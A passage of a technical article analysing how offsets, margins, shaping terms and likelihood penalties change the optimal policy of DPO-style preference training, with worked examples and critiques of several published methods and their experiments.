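This is the ordinary DPO loss with m − δ in place of m. It is lowest when m − δ = g, so the fitted gap is g + δ, and the implicit rewards fit r + b instead of r. This works for any number of responses at once, so the optimal policy is π* tilted by exp(b/β), the same as if b were added to the reward in RLHF. In the running example, an offset with b = 1 for C and 0 for A and B moves the optimum from (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) to about (0.094, 0.153, 0.753).

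The offset has no trainable parameters, so it has no gradient of its own, but it moves the optimum by changing how much each recorded choice contributes to the gradient. Each choice moves the gap towards its winner with weight σ(Δ − lead), where the lead is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. Suppose that annotators prefer y₁ 75% of the time, which is a true gap of 1.10, and that δ = 1, so Δ is 1 when y₁ wins and −1 when y₂ wins. At a fitted gap of 1.10, the choices for y₁ have a total weight of 0.357 and the choices for y₂ have 0.131. Training therefore widens the gap until it reaches 2.10, where both totals are 0.188.

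DPO already has an offset of this kind. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) rewrites the DPO loss with β log πθ as the score and β log πref(y_w|x) − β log πref(y_l|x) as the margin. In this form, b is β log πref and the tilt exp(b/β) is πref. Removing the reference policy from the loss therefore also removes it from the optimal policy.

These results assume that annotators sometimes disagree. Many datasets instead take their labels from a reward model that always picks the higher-scoring response. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, note that DPO then keeps widening the gap instead of settling at the true one. An offset still has much the same effect. If training adjusts one gap by itself in small steps, a run long enough to widen it to 4.57 without an offset will widen it to 5.55 with an offset of 1.

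### Shaping terms cancel or change the target

A shaping term with potential V telescopes to V(y) − V(x) over a whole response. Both responses in a pair share the prompt x, so V(x) cancels, and a term with weight α adds only the offset α(V(y_w) − V(y_l)).

If the terminal condition holds, this offset is zero, so the loss and its gradient equal those of DPO for every policy and every pair. If the condition fails, the offset tilts the optimal policy by exp(αV(y)/β). In reinforcement learning, a harmless shaping term can still speed up training by changing the critic's errors or the noise in the gradient. The DPO loss depends only on totals over whole responses, so a harmless shaping term has no effect on DPO training.

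*RED* (2024) divides a reward model's score for a response among its tokens. The sum of these token rewards differs from the original score only by the reward model's score for an empty response. That difference depends only on the prompt, so it cancels completely in the DPO derivation and leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

*2D-DPO* (2024) omits the terminal condition from its definition of equivalent rewards, and counts two token rewards as equivalent whenever they differ by the change in some potential. For text, any two token rewards differ in this way, so the definition, taken literally, makes all rewards equivalent. Rafailov and colleagues include the condition in *From r to Q* and prove that DPO can learn the optimal policy for any token-level reward, provided the two responses start from the same state and both run to a terminal state.

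### The teacher's value at the last token

Kwon and colleagues' method, Teacher Value-based Knowledge Distillation (TVKD), puts a shaping term into the DPO loss. Its potential comes from the teacher's logits, the raw scores that a language model turns into token probabilities. If Q(s, a) is the teacher's logit for token a after the partial response s, the potential is

V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β), with the sum over all tokens a.

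Kwon and colleagues claim in their Lemma 2 that adding the change in V to each token's reward leaves the optimal policy the same, but their proof does not establish this. They correctly reduce the sum to V at the end minus V at the start, then argue that this remainder depends on the end state and not on the actions taken. But the end state is the finished response, and every token choice changes it. They also derive a shaped action value that contains the potential of the next state, and conclude that the ranking of actions is the same. But the next state depends on the action, so the ranking can change.

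The appendices set the optimal value in the student's own problem to zero at the end of a response, but they don't do the same for the teacher's V. One derivation has a separate formula for the last token that omits the teacher's final value. However, it uses the general formula for every token when summing them to get the loss, so the final value reappears. Kwon and colleagues point out that the teacher's term has no gradient and affects only the margin, but as the pulls above show, changing the margin is enough to move the optimum.

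Suppose the teacher's final value is 1 for A and 0 for B and C, with α and β both 1. The optimum then moves to about (0.372, 0.223, 0.405). If Kwon and colleagues had set the final values to zero, TVKD would have no shaping effect with any teacher.

The loss in the main text also omits the reference policy, which the paper explains as a simplification. This omission changes the target even if the teacher's values cancel. In the example, the optimum becomes (0.090, 0.245, 0.665), the preference-matching policy. An appendix gives a version that includes the reference policy, but the experimental details do not specify which version produced the results.

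Another problem is that DPO does not determine the potential V. DPO trains the teacher only through its probabilities, and adding the same number to all of a state's logits shifts V by that number without changing those probabilities. For example, replacing the logits with β times the log-probabilities would leave the teacher's policy unchanged but make V zero everywhere. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO fits an advantage function, which does not determine the value of the state. The raw logits may still carry useful information about quality, but that would have to be tested empirically.

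### What the teacher experiments show

In their main experiment, Kwon and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as its teacher. On the DPO-MIX-7K dataset, TVKD scored 3.97 on MT-Bench, compared with 3.70 for plain DPO and 3.73 for the best competing distillation method. On HelpSteer2, TVKD scored 3.98 and DPO scored 3.77. TVKD also did better than DPO on both datasets when scored by a separate reward model and in pairwise comparisons by an automatic judge. The method probably produced a somewhat better small model in this setting.

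Kwon and colleagues also replaced V with other quantities computed from the teacher. Plain DPO, which scored 3.70, is the natural baseline for the scores in the table.

| Quantity from the teacher | Kwon and colleagues' classification | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| V, as in TVKD | state-based | 3.97 |
| Gap between the two highest token probabilities | state-based | 3.90 |
| Highest token probability | state-based | 3.79 |
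| Average logit | state-based | 3.45 |
| Logit of the chosen token | action-based | 3.61 |
| Log-probability of the chosen token | action-based | 3.43 |

Kwon and colleagues say that the state-based terms all preserve the optimal policy and the action-based ones do not. If the four state-based terms satisfied the terminal condition, they would all result in the same loss, and their scores would differ only by chance. The scores range from 3.45 to 3.97. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the quality of the signal matters as well as the theoretical guarantee. A simpler explanation is that the guarantee does not hold, so each term gives the student a different target.

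The distinction between state-based and action-based terms does not matter for text. The log-probability of the chosen token is the change in a potential, the log-probability of the response so far. Like the other terms, it changes the optimal policy because the potential's final value differs between responses.

Two other measurements confirm that the terms do not cancel. Kwon and colleagues test how often the summed shaping term is higher for the preferred response. If the terminal condition held, every pair would tie. Instead, the preferred response has the higher sum in 25.82% of pairs, and in most pairs the teacher's term is higher for the rejected response. They present the 25.82% as an improvement on the 19.56% they get from log-probabilities, but chance would give 50%. They also find that performance peaks at α = 0.7 and falls on either side, whereas α would have no effect if the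 term cancelled.

The size of the gain is uncertain. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) found that it separates training methods poorly and that small differences may be random. Kwon and colleagues' baseline varies by more than the gain. In an experiment with a different teacher but the same student model and dataset, plain DPO scored 3.28, although DPO does not use a teacher, and TVKD scored 3.38. With a 500-million-parameter student the scores were 3.22 and 3.21, and with a three-billion-parameter student they were 5.19 and 5.08.

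TVKD also led plain DPO by 41.6 to 35.5 on average across a collection of standard tests, but about four-fifths of that lead comes from plain DPO's oddly low TruthfulQA score of 0.6, down from 29.5 before preference training. On HelpSteer2, where DPO's TruthfulQA score did not fall sharply, the two averages are 41.4 and 41.2.

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate or noisy teacher value could interfere with training and lead to a worse policy, and that they did not test weak or mismatched teachers. They did try a teacher without preference training, which scored 3.73 on HelpSteer2, slightly below plain DPO. They attribute the risk to training dynamics and maintain that the optimal policy is unaffected. But if the shaping term cancelled, even a useless teacher could not make the policy worse.

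*TGDPO* (2025) also brings token-level rewards from another model into the DPO loss, but it doesn't rely on the optimal policy staying unchanged. It explicitly changes the reinforcement learning objective, derives the optimal policy of the new objective, and builds the loss from that policy.

### Constant margins

A constant margin sets the same target lead for the winner in every pair, an idea that predates most DPO variants. The SLiC-HF loss, as reproduced by Liu and colleagues, penalises a pair only until the winner's log-probability exceeds the loser's by a fixed δ. Without its likelihood term, the loss for a single pair is minimised at a gap of δ whether 51% or 99% of annotators prefer the winner, so it discards the strength of the preference.

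SimPO keeps the logistic loss and subtracts a constant γ inside σ. This margin cannot be a bonus b(y) on individual responses, because b(y_w) − b(y_l) would change sign if y₂ won instead of y₁, while γ stays the same. Meng and colleagues mention that statisticians call such a margin a home advantage, but in sport the home team is known before the match and has its advantage whether it wins or loses. In SimPO, the advantage always goes to the response that lost.

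With a constant margin, the model's probabilities for the two possible outcomes no longer sum to one. With γ = 1 and equal scores, each response wins with probability 0.27, which leaves 0.46 unassigned. Annotators in these datasets have to choose one response, so the remainder can't be read as the probability of a tie.

For a single pair with true gap g, setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives the fitted gap:

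m = g/2 + arcsinh(e^γ · sinh(g/2)).

| True preference rate | True gap | Fitted gap with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 3.90 |

The offset leaves ties unchanged, but it nearly doubles small gaps and increases large ones by almost γ. When 75% of annotators prefer the better response, the fitted policy behaves as if 86% did.

With three or more responses, these fitted gaps are inconsistent. Any policy assigns one implicit reward to each response, so the gaps from A to B and from B to C must add up to the gap from A to C. In the running example, the true gaps are 1, 1 and 2. A margin of 1 changes them to 1.65, 1.65 and 2.88, but the first two add up to 3.30, so no policy can match all three. The same happens for any positive γ because the formula for m is not proportional to g.

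If all three pairs are equally common and the margin is added to ordinary DPO with β = 1, the fitted gaps are a compromise of about 1.54, 1.54 and 3.08, and the optimal policy is (0.080, 0.224, 0.697). Plain DPO would reach the same policy with β divided by 1.54. This equivalence holds because the rewards are evenly spaced, but a constant margin generally widens gaps, much as a lower β does.

With a constant margin, the optimal policy also depends on which pairs the annotators compared. If the data compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, the optimum becomes (0.067, 0.209, 0.724). Plain DPO would reach the same policy from either dataset.

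### SimPO's target and its results

Besides adding a margin γ, SimPO drops the reference policy and divides each response's log-probability by its length. Even with γ = 0, (β/length) · log π(y|x) equals the reward plus a constant at the optimum for noisy Bradley-Terry data. Small differences per token multiply over a long response. With the example's lengths of 100, 150 and 300 tokens and β = 2, which is in the range Meng and colleagues recommend, A and B together have a probability below 10⁻³². They also compare SimPO with R-DPO, which puts a length penalty inside σ. That penalty is a difference between two responses, so R-DPO has the same target as a length penalty in the reward.

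The effect of the margin on SimPO's results varied with the starting model. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length.

| Starting model (Mistral 7B) | DPO | SimPO with γ = 0 | SimPO with tuned γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model after supervised training | 15.1% | 16.8% | 21.5% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 26.8% | 30.9% | 32.1% |

For the base model, most of SimPO's lead over DPO came from the margin, but for the instruction-tuned model it came mostly from the other changes.

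When Meng and colleagues raised γ, the implicit reward ranked a larger share of held-out pairs correctly. The win rate rose at first and then fell, and the winning responses became less likely under the model. Meng and colleagues suggest a trade-off between approximating the true rewards and keeping the likelihoods well calibrated. The algebra is consistent with this, since a larger margin exaggerates the gaps between rewards even when it helps to order them correctly. Ranking accuracy depends only on the order, so it doesn't measure the exaggeration.

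Relatedly, γ is hard to tune because, as *ξ-DPO* (2026) finds, the effect of SimPO's margin depends on how the reward gaps in the dataset are distributed. In the formula above, the same γ nearly doubles the gap for a close pair but adds only a third to a gap of 2.94. The paper therefore expresses the margin as a ratio and sets it from the model's reward gaps before training.

### Margins that depend on scores

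Some datasets record how much better the winner was, through a rating or a classifier's score. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use this information to set the margin. Their method, ODPO, has the offset

Δ = α · f(score(x, y_w) − score(x, y_l)),

where f is an increasing function and α sets the strength. They justify it by adding random noise to the two implicit rewards. With noise from a Gumbel distribution, the chance that the winner comes out ahead is the Bradley-Terry probability, and the chance that it comes out ahead by more than Δ is σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) − Δ). This gives the loss a probabilistic meaning, but for a different event from the one in the data. The annotator reported that the winner was ahead, not that it was ahead by Δ.

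If f is the identity, the offset is α times the difference between the two responses' scores, and the optimal policy is reweighted by exp(α · score/β). If the score is also the true reward, this multiplies the reward by 1 + α, or equivalently divides β by 1 + α.

Amini and colleagues mostly use the logarithm of the score difference, which has no such formula and makes many offsets negative. In their film-review experiment, scores run from 0 to 2. Two reviews that differ by 0.1 get an offset of −2.3, and two that differ by 1.9 get +0.64. At the start of training, the clear pair gets about seven times the gradient weight of the close one, whereas DPO would weight them equally. So in practice this version of ODPO gives near-ties little weight, as well as pushing clear pairs further apart.

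The experiments compare methods by the reward they reach at a given KL divergence from the starting model. This is the right comparison because an offset that only imitated a lower β would move the model along DPO's own trade-off curve without improving on it. ODPO improved on that curve. When GPT-2 Large was trained to write positive reviews, ODPO produced every point on the best trade-off curve with 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, and 66% of the points with 7,500. In a similar test on reducing toxicity, it produced every point with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, and 57% with 10,000.

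ODPO's advantage in the toxicity test was largest with little data, which suggests that the scores add information missing from a small set of preference labels. In these two experiments, the winner was always the response with the higher score, so the labels never disagreed and the loss had no finite optimum. The results show what an offset does in a finite run, but not which policy training would approach with noisy labels.

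Two further tests match the algebra. Raising α from 0 to 1 increased rewards but moved the model further from its starting point. The logarithmic offset reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, while the unscaled difference needed a divergence of about 1 for the same reward. The evidence from summaries of Reddit posts is weaker. On only 100 test posts, GPT-4 preferred ODPO's summaries to DPO's 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time at five sampling temperatures.

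### Adaptive margins

More recent methods give each pair its own margin but differ in which pairs get a larger one. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* gives larger margins to pairs with a wide reward gap, on the grounds that their labels are more reliable. The method adjusts the margins during training, and a penalty keeps them near a common baseline. Without the penalty, training could lower the loss by sending the margins towards minus infinity.

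*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) does the reverse. It trains a reward model first, then weights each pair's DPO loss so that close pairs count more and clear pairs count less. Rho doesn't claim that the target stays the same. Under Proposition 4.1, a pair with true gap h ends up with a fitted gap of c · h, where c is above 1 for close pairs and below 1 for clear ones.

The proposition can't hold for all pairs at once when c varies. In the running example, the gaps from A to B and from B to C would each be c(1), and the gap from A to C would be 2c(2). The first two gaps sum to the third only if c(1) = c(2), and then the method only rescales β for these responses.

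The reduction for clear pairs also mostly disappears in the version that Rho trains. To keep mislabelled pairs from getting very large weights, he sets the weight to 1 whenever the reward model strongly prefers the losing response. But those rare pairs limit the fitted gap. Suppose the true gap is 8, the threshold for a clear pair is 7 and c is 0.5. Under the proposition, the fitted gap would be 4, but with the capped weights it is 7.98, almost the same as with plain DPO.

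This fits Rho's experiments with Qwen2.5 7B on Reddit summaries. Against DPO, the full method's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 31 to 35 percentage points. A version that only strengthened close pairs did about as well at most sampling temperatures, but the full method led by 5.2 points under greedy decoding. If most pairs count as close, strengthening them resembles lowering β. Rho tried only 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO's β, so a lower value might have closed part of the gap.

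Amini and colleagues widen the gaps that are already wide, while Rho widens the narrow ones. Both report better summaries than DPO's on data from the same Reddit collection, though they use different models and subsets of the data. The two methods have such different targets that preserving DPO's optimum can't explain both results.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) derives its margin from a version of RLHF with added constraints. The margin is γ times the sum of 1/π*(y_w|x) and 1/π*(y_l|x). Since π* is unknown, the paper substitutes the reference policy, which keeps the margin fixed during training but makes the loss only an approximation of the derived one. Like SimPO's constant, this sum stays the same when the winner and loser swap, so it does not correspond to a bonus on each response. The margin is also hard to scale, because a 100-token response can easily have a probability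 of 10⁻⁷⁰, which would make the margin 10⁷⁰ times γ.

Deng and colleagues' method, AMaPO, starts from SimPO and lets the margin depend on the policy as it trains. It compares each pair's current lead with the average lead in the batch. In a typical batch, where the average is positive, pairs above it get no margin, and pairs below it get one that grows exponentially with the shortfall. Each update treats the margin as a constant. Deng and colleagues want to focus training on the pairs that the model ranks incorrectly.

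The method can't distinguish a mistake by the model from an unusual choice by an annotator. Suppose every pair has a true preference rate of 75% and the model ranks them all correctly. The method then treats the 25% of choices that go the other way as errors and gives them a large margin, while the majority's choices get none. With β = 3 (the value that did best in one of the experiments) and very large batches, training settles at a gap of about 0.70, which corresponds to a preference rate of 67%. The true gap is 1.10, and SimPO with a constant margin of 1 would fit 1.78.

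On AlpacaEval 2, AMaPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from SimPO's 22.0% to 26.4% for the base version of Llama 3 8B, and from 44.7% to 46.1% for the instruction-tuned version. Deng and colleagues describe every component of the margin as essential. Removing any of them lowered the base model's win rate, but for the instruction-tuned model, three of the four simplified versions did better than the full method. The best, at 48.6%, left out the rule that gives correctly ranked pairs no margin.

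## Penalties added beside the preference loss

A penalty P(π) is added to the preference loss L(π) outside σ, whereas an offset goes inside it. Training then minimises L(π) + λP(π), where λ is the penalty's weight. If the policy π* that minimises L also minimises P, it also minimises the sum. A penalty that is the same for every policy meets this condition.

A penalty P that leaves π* optimal at every positive weight λ must itself be minimised at π*. Otherwise some other policy has a lower penalty, and a large enough λ makes that policy better on the sum. At a single small weight, π* can stay optimal only if P is flat there, because L already is. KL penalties and likelihood terms are convex in the policy, so any point where they are flat is a minimum. Adding one of them at any positive weight therefore moves the optimum unless π* also minimises the penalty.

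Few penalties in use leave the optimal policy π* unchanged. The negated RLHF objective, −J, would do so if it used the same reward, β and reference policy as the DPO loss, because it then equals β · KL(π ‖ π*) plus a constant, which is minimized at π*. An extra KL penalty towards the reference policy changes the optimum, because that penalty is minimized at πref.

### A likelihood term on winning responses

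The most common penalty is the negative log-likelihood of the winning response, also called the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss because it is used to train models to imitate example responses. Over many comparisons, it is lowest when the policy produces each response in proportion to its share of the wins.

In the running example, if annotators compare all three pairs equally often, 12.9% of the winners are A, 33.3% are B and 53.7% are C. The table shows the effect of the term at a weight of 1, for that dataset and for one in which 80% of the comparisons are between A and B.

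| Comparisons | Plain DPO | Likelihood term alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally common | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 0.129, 0.333, 0.537 | 0.151, 0.314, 0.535 |
| 80% A–B, 10% B–C, 10% A–C | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 0.227, 0.612, 0.161 | 0.248, 0.536, 0.216 |

Plain DPO has the same optimum for both datasets because the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Adding the likelihood term makes the optima differ. In the second dataset, B becomes the most likely response only because annotators saw it more often than C and it usually beat A.

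The likelihood term leaves the optimal policy unchanged in special cases. For example, with two responses, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the policy that optimizes the preference loss gives each response a probability equal to its win rate, and this policy also optimizes the likelihood term.

How far the optimum moves depends on β as well as λ. Let wᵢ be response i's share of the wins in the data, and ŵᵢ the share that the policy's implicit rewards predict. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

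β(wᵢ − ŵᵢ) = λ(πᵢ − wᵢ).

The error in the predicted wins is therefore proportional to λ/β, and converting implicit rewards into log-probabilities divides by β again. With β = 0.1, B's target probability in the example is only 0.007%. Adding a likelihood term with a weight of 0.03 raises it to 14% if all pairs are equally common.

Many implementations divide the log-likelihood by the response's length, as in Lambert's example. This weakens the term and also moves its minimum, where each response's probability is now proportional to its wins per token. With lengths of 100, 150 and 300 tokens, the probabilities are (0.244, 0.419, 0.337), so dividing by length shifts probability toward shorter winning responses.

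*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tests DPO with a likelihood term at weights from 0.01 to 0.5, and the best AlpacaEval 2.0 score came at 0.03. The paper's formula defines the term over whole responses, but the paper reports that at a weight of 0.5 the term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. That loss starts at 0.693, so the likelihood loss was about 1.4, which is plausible per token but not for a whole response. If responses average 300 tokens, a weight of 0.03 on the per-token loss is equivalent to 0.0001 on the whole-response loss. In the example, that weight would raise the odds of B against C by about 5% with β at 0.1, but by a factor of more than 100 with β at 0.01.

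The paper capped the weight at 0.5 so that the likelihood term would not dominate. The size of a loss term is a poor guide to whether it dominates, because adding a constant changes the size without changing the gradient.

### Why developers add it

The DPO loss depends only on how far the winner's log-ratio exceeds the loser's. It can fall while both responses become less likely, if the loser's probability falls faster. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO driving both probabilities towards zero and cites eleven earlier papers on the problem, which researchers call likelihood displacement.

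A response's probability should sometimes fall, even if the response wins some comparisons. In the example, A's probability should drop from 0.5 to 0.179. A drop is a concern when the lost probability goes to responses that nobody has compared.

In one of those eleven papers, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a model over several rounds on its own right and wrong solutions to reasoning problems, adding a likelihood term on the right ones. The right and wrong labels are free of noise, so the term need not conflict with DPO. The DPO loss approaches its lower limit as the wrong solutions become impossible, and the likelihood term determines how the probability is divided among the right ones, which the DPO loss leaves unspecified.

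InstructGPT's pretraining term (2022) also avoids a conflict, but for a different reason. An unrestricted policy can choose its distribution for each prompt separately. If none of the pretraining text begins with a preference prompt, the term constrains the policy only where the RLHF objective does not apply, so the optimal policy for the preference prompts stays the same. A real model uses the same parameters for both kinds of text, so the term can still change how it answers the preference prompts.

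*Reg-DPO* (2025) applies SFT-regularised DPO to video generation. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose likelihood falls sharply. It adds a regularisation term that targets these tokens and keeps the likelihood of DPO's winning responses roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the term stops displacement, but it does not show where the new optimum lies.

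### Choosing among policies with the same loss

When the comparisons cover only some of the responses, more than one policy may minimize the preference loss. For example, if annotators compare only responses B and C, the loss doesn't determine the probability of a third response, A. Adding a penalty with a very small weight λ narrows the choice. As λ shrinks to zero, the only policies that remain optimal are those with the lowest penalty among the policies that minimize the preference loss.

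Different penalties decide differently:

- A vanishing likelihood term on the winners selects (0, 0.356, 0.644), since any probability given to A is unavailable to B and C.
- A vanishing KL penalty towards the reference policy selects (0.530, 0.167, 0.303).

Both policies have the lowest possible DPO loss on these comparisons, but neither is the target policy, which gives A a probability of 0.179. No penalty could recover that probability, because the data contain no information about A. At a weight of 1, the likelihood term also distorts the ratio of C to B, which the data do determine, raising it from 1.81 to 2.24.

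Real datasets usually hold one labelled comparison per prompt. The DPO loss for that comparison approaches zero as the loser's probability approaches zero, and a policy that always gives the winner also minimises the likelihood term. So on the recorded labels, adding the term at any weight only selects among policies that already minimise the DPO loss. But the term does change the optimal policy if the loss is computed over the annotators' full preferences, which include the times they would have chosen the other response.

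### The likelihood term as pessimism

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason for breaking ties in favour of the winners. In its example, the only comparison is one in which a beats b, and a third response, c, has not been compared with either. The true rewards of a, b and c are 1, 0.5 and 0. A policy that splits its probability equally between a and c minimises the DPO loss, although c is the worst response. With the likelihood term added, the optimal policy puts all its probability on a.

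Their general argument sets the policy against an adversary. The adversary picks a reward function that fits the comparisons reasonably well but makes the policy look as bad as possible next to a baseline, here the winning responses. The policy is chosen to do best against this adversary:

max over π, min over r of η · (average r under π − average r of the winners − β · KL(π ‖ πref)) + fitting loss of r.

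The adversary can assign a low reward to any response the data do not cover, so the policy gains little from such responses. The number η controls the adversary's strength.

The next step swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed r, the best policy is π_r, the usual KL-regularised target, and its average reward minus the KL penalty is β log Z(x). The winner's reward is β log(π_r(y_w|x)/πref(y_w|x)) + β log Z(x). Subtracting the second from the first cancels log Z, which leaves −β log π_r(y_w|x) and a constant. The whole objective becomes

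DPO loss + ηβ · (−log π(y_w|x)),

which is DPO with a likelihood term. Liu and colleagues call it Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

The swap requires the set of possible reward functions to be compact and to satisfy a form of convexity. Linear reward models can meet these conditions, but the functions a fixed-size neural network can represent do not usually form a convex set. The equivalence therefore motivates using the loss on real language models, but its proof does not generally cover them.

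The main theorem bounds how far the learned policy's average true reward can fall below a competing policy's. With N comparisons, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The theorem assumes that the true reward lies between 0 and R and belongs to the set of rewards under consideration, and that the comparisons cover the competing policy, though they need not cover every response. With the B-against-C data, the theorem can guarantee a policy nearly as good as always answering C, but if A were the best response, it would not guarantee finding A.

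The guarantee is useful mainly for the rate at which the shortfall shrinks as comparisons are added, because its constants are very large. The bound includes a factor of (1 + e^R)², which is about 22,000 when R is 5. With 60,000 comparisons, the bound on the shortfall is then more than 50, although the largest possible shortfall is 5.

The theorem also does not preserve the target policy. In it, η and β are both proportional to 1/√N, so the weight of the likelihood term falls as 1/N and the KL penalty also shrinks. The policy approaches the hard optimum, which has the highest average reward, rather than the soft optimum at a fixed β.

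Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two models of about seven billion parameters, with η set to 0.005. RPO kept the winning responses clearly more likely than DPO did, but the evidence that it produced better answers is weaker.

| | Mistral-based model, DPO | with RPO | Gemma-based model, DPO | with RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred by GPT-4, of 150 prompts | 44.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| MT-Bench | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
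| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

All six comparisons favour RPO, but with 150 prompts neither GPT-4 result is distinguishable from an even split. The experiment supports the claim that a small likelihood term prevents displacement without harming the model. It does not test the adversarial explanation, because any other penalty that kept the preferred responses probable might have worked as well.

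### Is DPO's optimum the one developers want?

So far the minimiser of the plain DPO loss has served as the standard. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* challenges that. Its Theorem 3.5 states that the two methods optimise the same objective if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives every preferred response a higher probability than the response it beat. By the formula for the target policy, this requires

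log(πref(y_w|x)/πref(y_l|x)) > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β.

A reference policy that strongly favours the worse response violates the condition. If the reference probabilities in the example were (0.9, 0.08, 0.02), the target policy would be (0.711, 0.172, 0.117), which ranks the responses in exactly the wrong order.

But DPO has the same optimum here. If annotators follow Bradley-Terry and compare all three pairs, their preferences determine the true reward gaps, and (0.711, 0.172, 0.117) is the only policy with those implicit reward gaps. The "only if" half of the theorem is therefore false under the paper's Bradley-Terry assumption.

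The error is in the proof, which takes a pair that violates the condition, widens the policy's gap in favour of the winner, and shows that the DPO loss falls. This calculation counts only the comparisons that the better response wins. If the true gap is 1, widening the policy's gap from 1 to 1.5 lowers the loss on those comparisons from 0.313 to 0.201. But annotators choose the other response 27% of the time, and when those comparisons are included, widening the gap raises the average loss from 0.582 to 0.605. The proof also never uses the fact that the condition is violated, so the same steps would show that DPO and RLHF differ even when the condition holds, which contradicts the other half of the theorem. According to an appendix in the same paper, substituting the policy for the reward is valid whichever response the target prefers.

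Two other papers prove the equivalence without any such condition. In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026) restrict rewards to values between −R and R, and policies to those that are KL-optimal for some such reward. Their Theorem 7 shows that DPO and RLHF then have the same set of optimal policies on any dataset. If a policy had a lower DPO loss than the RLHF policy, its implicit reward, up to a prompt-only term, would fit the comparisons better than the reward RLHF learned. This is impossible because RLHF learned the best-fitting reward. The same argument works in reverse.

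The limits on the reward also keep the optimum finite when the labels never disagree, whereas plain DPO has no finite optimum in that case. In a companion result, Wei and colleagues show that subtracting an exploration bonus from the implicit reward inside the DPO loss moves the optimum in the same way as adding the bonus to the learned reward in RLHF, as expected from the algebra for offsets.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* shows that the equivalence holds even when annotators have different preferences that no single Bradley-Terry reward describes. Both methods fit the same model to the same comparisons, so they make the same error. Their results are the same as long as the KL weights match.

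### What a poor reference policy does to the target

The theorem in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* fails, but the paper raises a fair objection to the optimal policy of the RLHF objective. A policy that prefers A with 71% probability exactly solves that objective, but few developers would want it.

The paper reports that 45.5% of the pairs in its dataset violate the condition, for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with β at 0.1. We can probably infer little about the model from this rate, because the condition compares the probabilities of two particular strings, and a longer answer is usually less probable, however good it is. The reference policy's log-ratio between the two responses has a standard deviation of 46.69, while the reward shifts it by only 0.20 on average. We would expect a violation rate near one half if string probability were almost unrelated to quality.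 The reward scale also looks wrong for Bradley-Terry. A shift of 0.20 with β at 0.1 means an average reward gap of 0.02, at which annotators would choose the better response only 50.5% of the time.

The experiments with deliberately damaged reference policies are more informative. The reference model was first trained on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, and preference training used the rest. DPO's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. The paper's own method, CPO, which adds the margin described earlier, reached 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. With the undamaged reference policy, under a different automatic judge, CPO led by only 26.6% to 25.1%. Changing the target does seem to help when the reference policy is bad. However, the size of the margin in these runs is unclear, because with γ at 0.25 the printed formula gives such large margins for ordinary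 responses that every pair would have the maximum gradient weight.

CPO starts by adding a penalty to the RLHF objective, γ times the average of log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), to push winners above losers. As printed, this objective has no maximum. In the example, A loses more often than it wins, so the added term rises without limit as A's probability approaches zero, while the KL penalty stays finite. The paper derives its margin from a first-order condition, which can describe at best a local maximum. A penalty that rewards unlikely losers can overwhelm the rest of the objective at any positive weight, unlike the likelihood term on winners.

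### When the choice of pairs decides the optimum

If preferences do not follow Bradley-Terry, the optimum of even plain DPO depends on which responses annotators compare. For example, given three new responses X, Y and Z, people might prefer X to Y 55% of the time, X to Z 55% of the time, and Y to Z 95% of the time. X beats both of the others, but no set of three Bradley-Terry rewards reproduces these rates.

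With a uniform reference policy, β = 1 and all pairs equally common, DPO's optimum gives X, Y and Z probabilities of about 0.337, 0.524 and 0.138. Y has the highest probability because it beats Z decisively. If only 5% of the comparisons are between Y and Z, and the rest are split evenly between the two pairs that include X, the probabilities become about 0.377, 0.361 and 0.263, and X has the highest.

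Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study this dependence in Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). IPO maximises the probability of beating a response drawn from a sampling distribution μ, minus a KL penalty, and does not assume Bradley-Terry. In the notation used here, its optimum is proportional to

πref(y|x) · exp(p_μ(y)/β),

where p_μ(y) is the average probability that y beats a response drawn from μ. The sampling distribution is part of the formula, so it can matter even when Bradley-Terry holds.

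No fixed sampling distribution μ guarantees that a response that beats all others gets the highest probability. For any particular set of preferences with such a response, some μ does give it the highest probability, and this can be a natural μ that samples better responses more often. With three or more responses, there are consistent preference orders for which a suitable μ can put the best response in any position except last.

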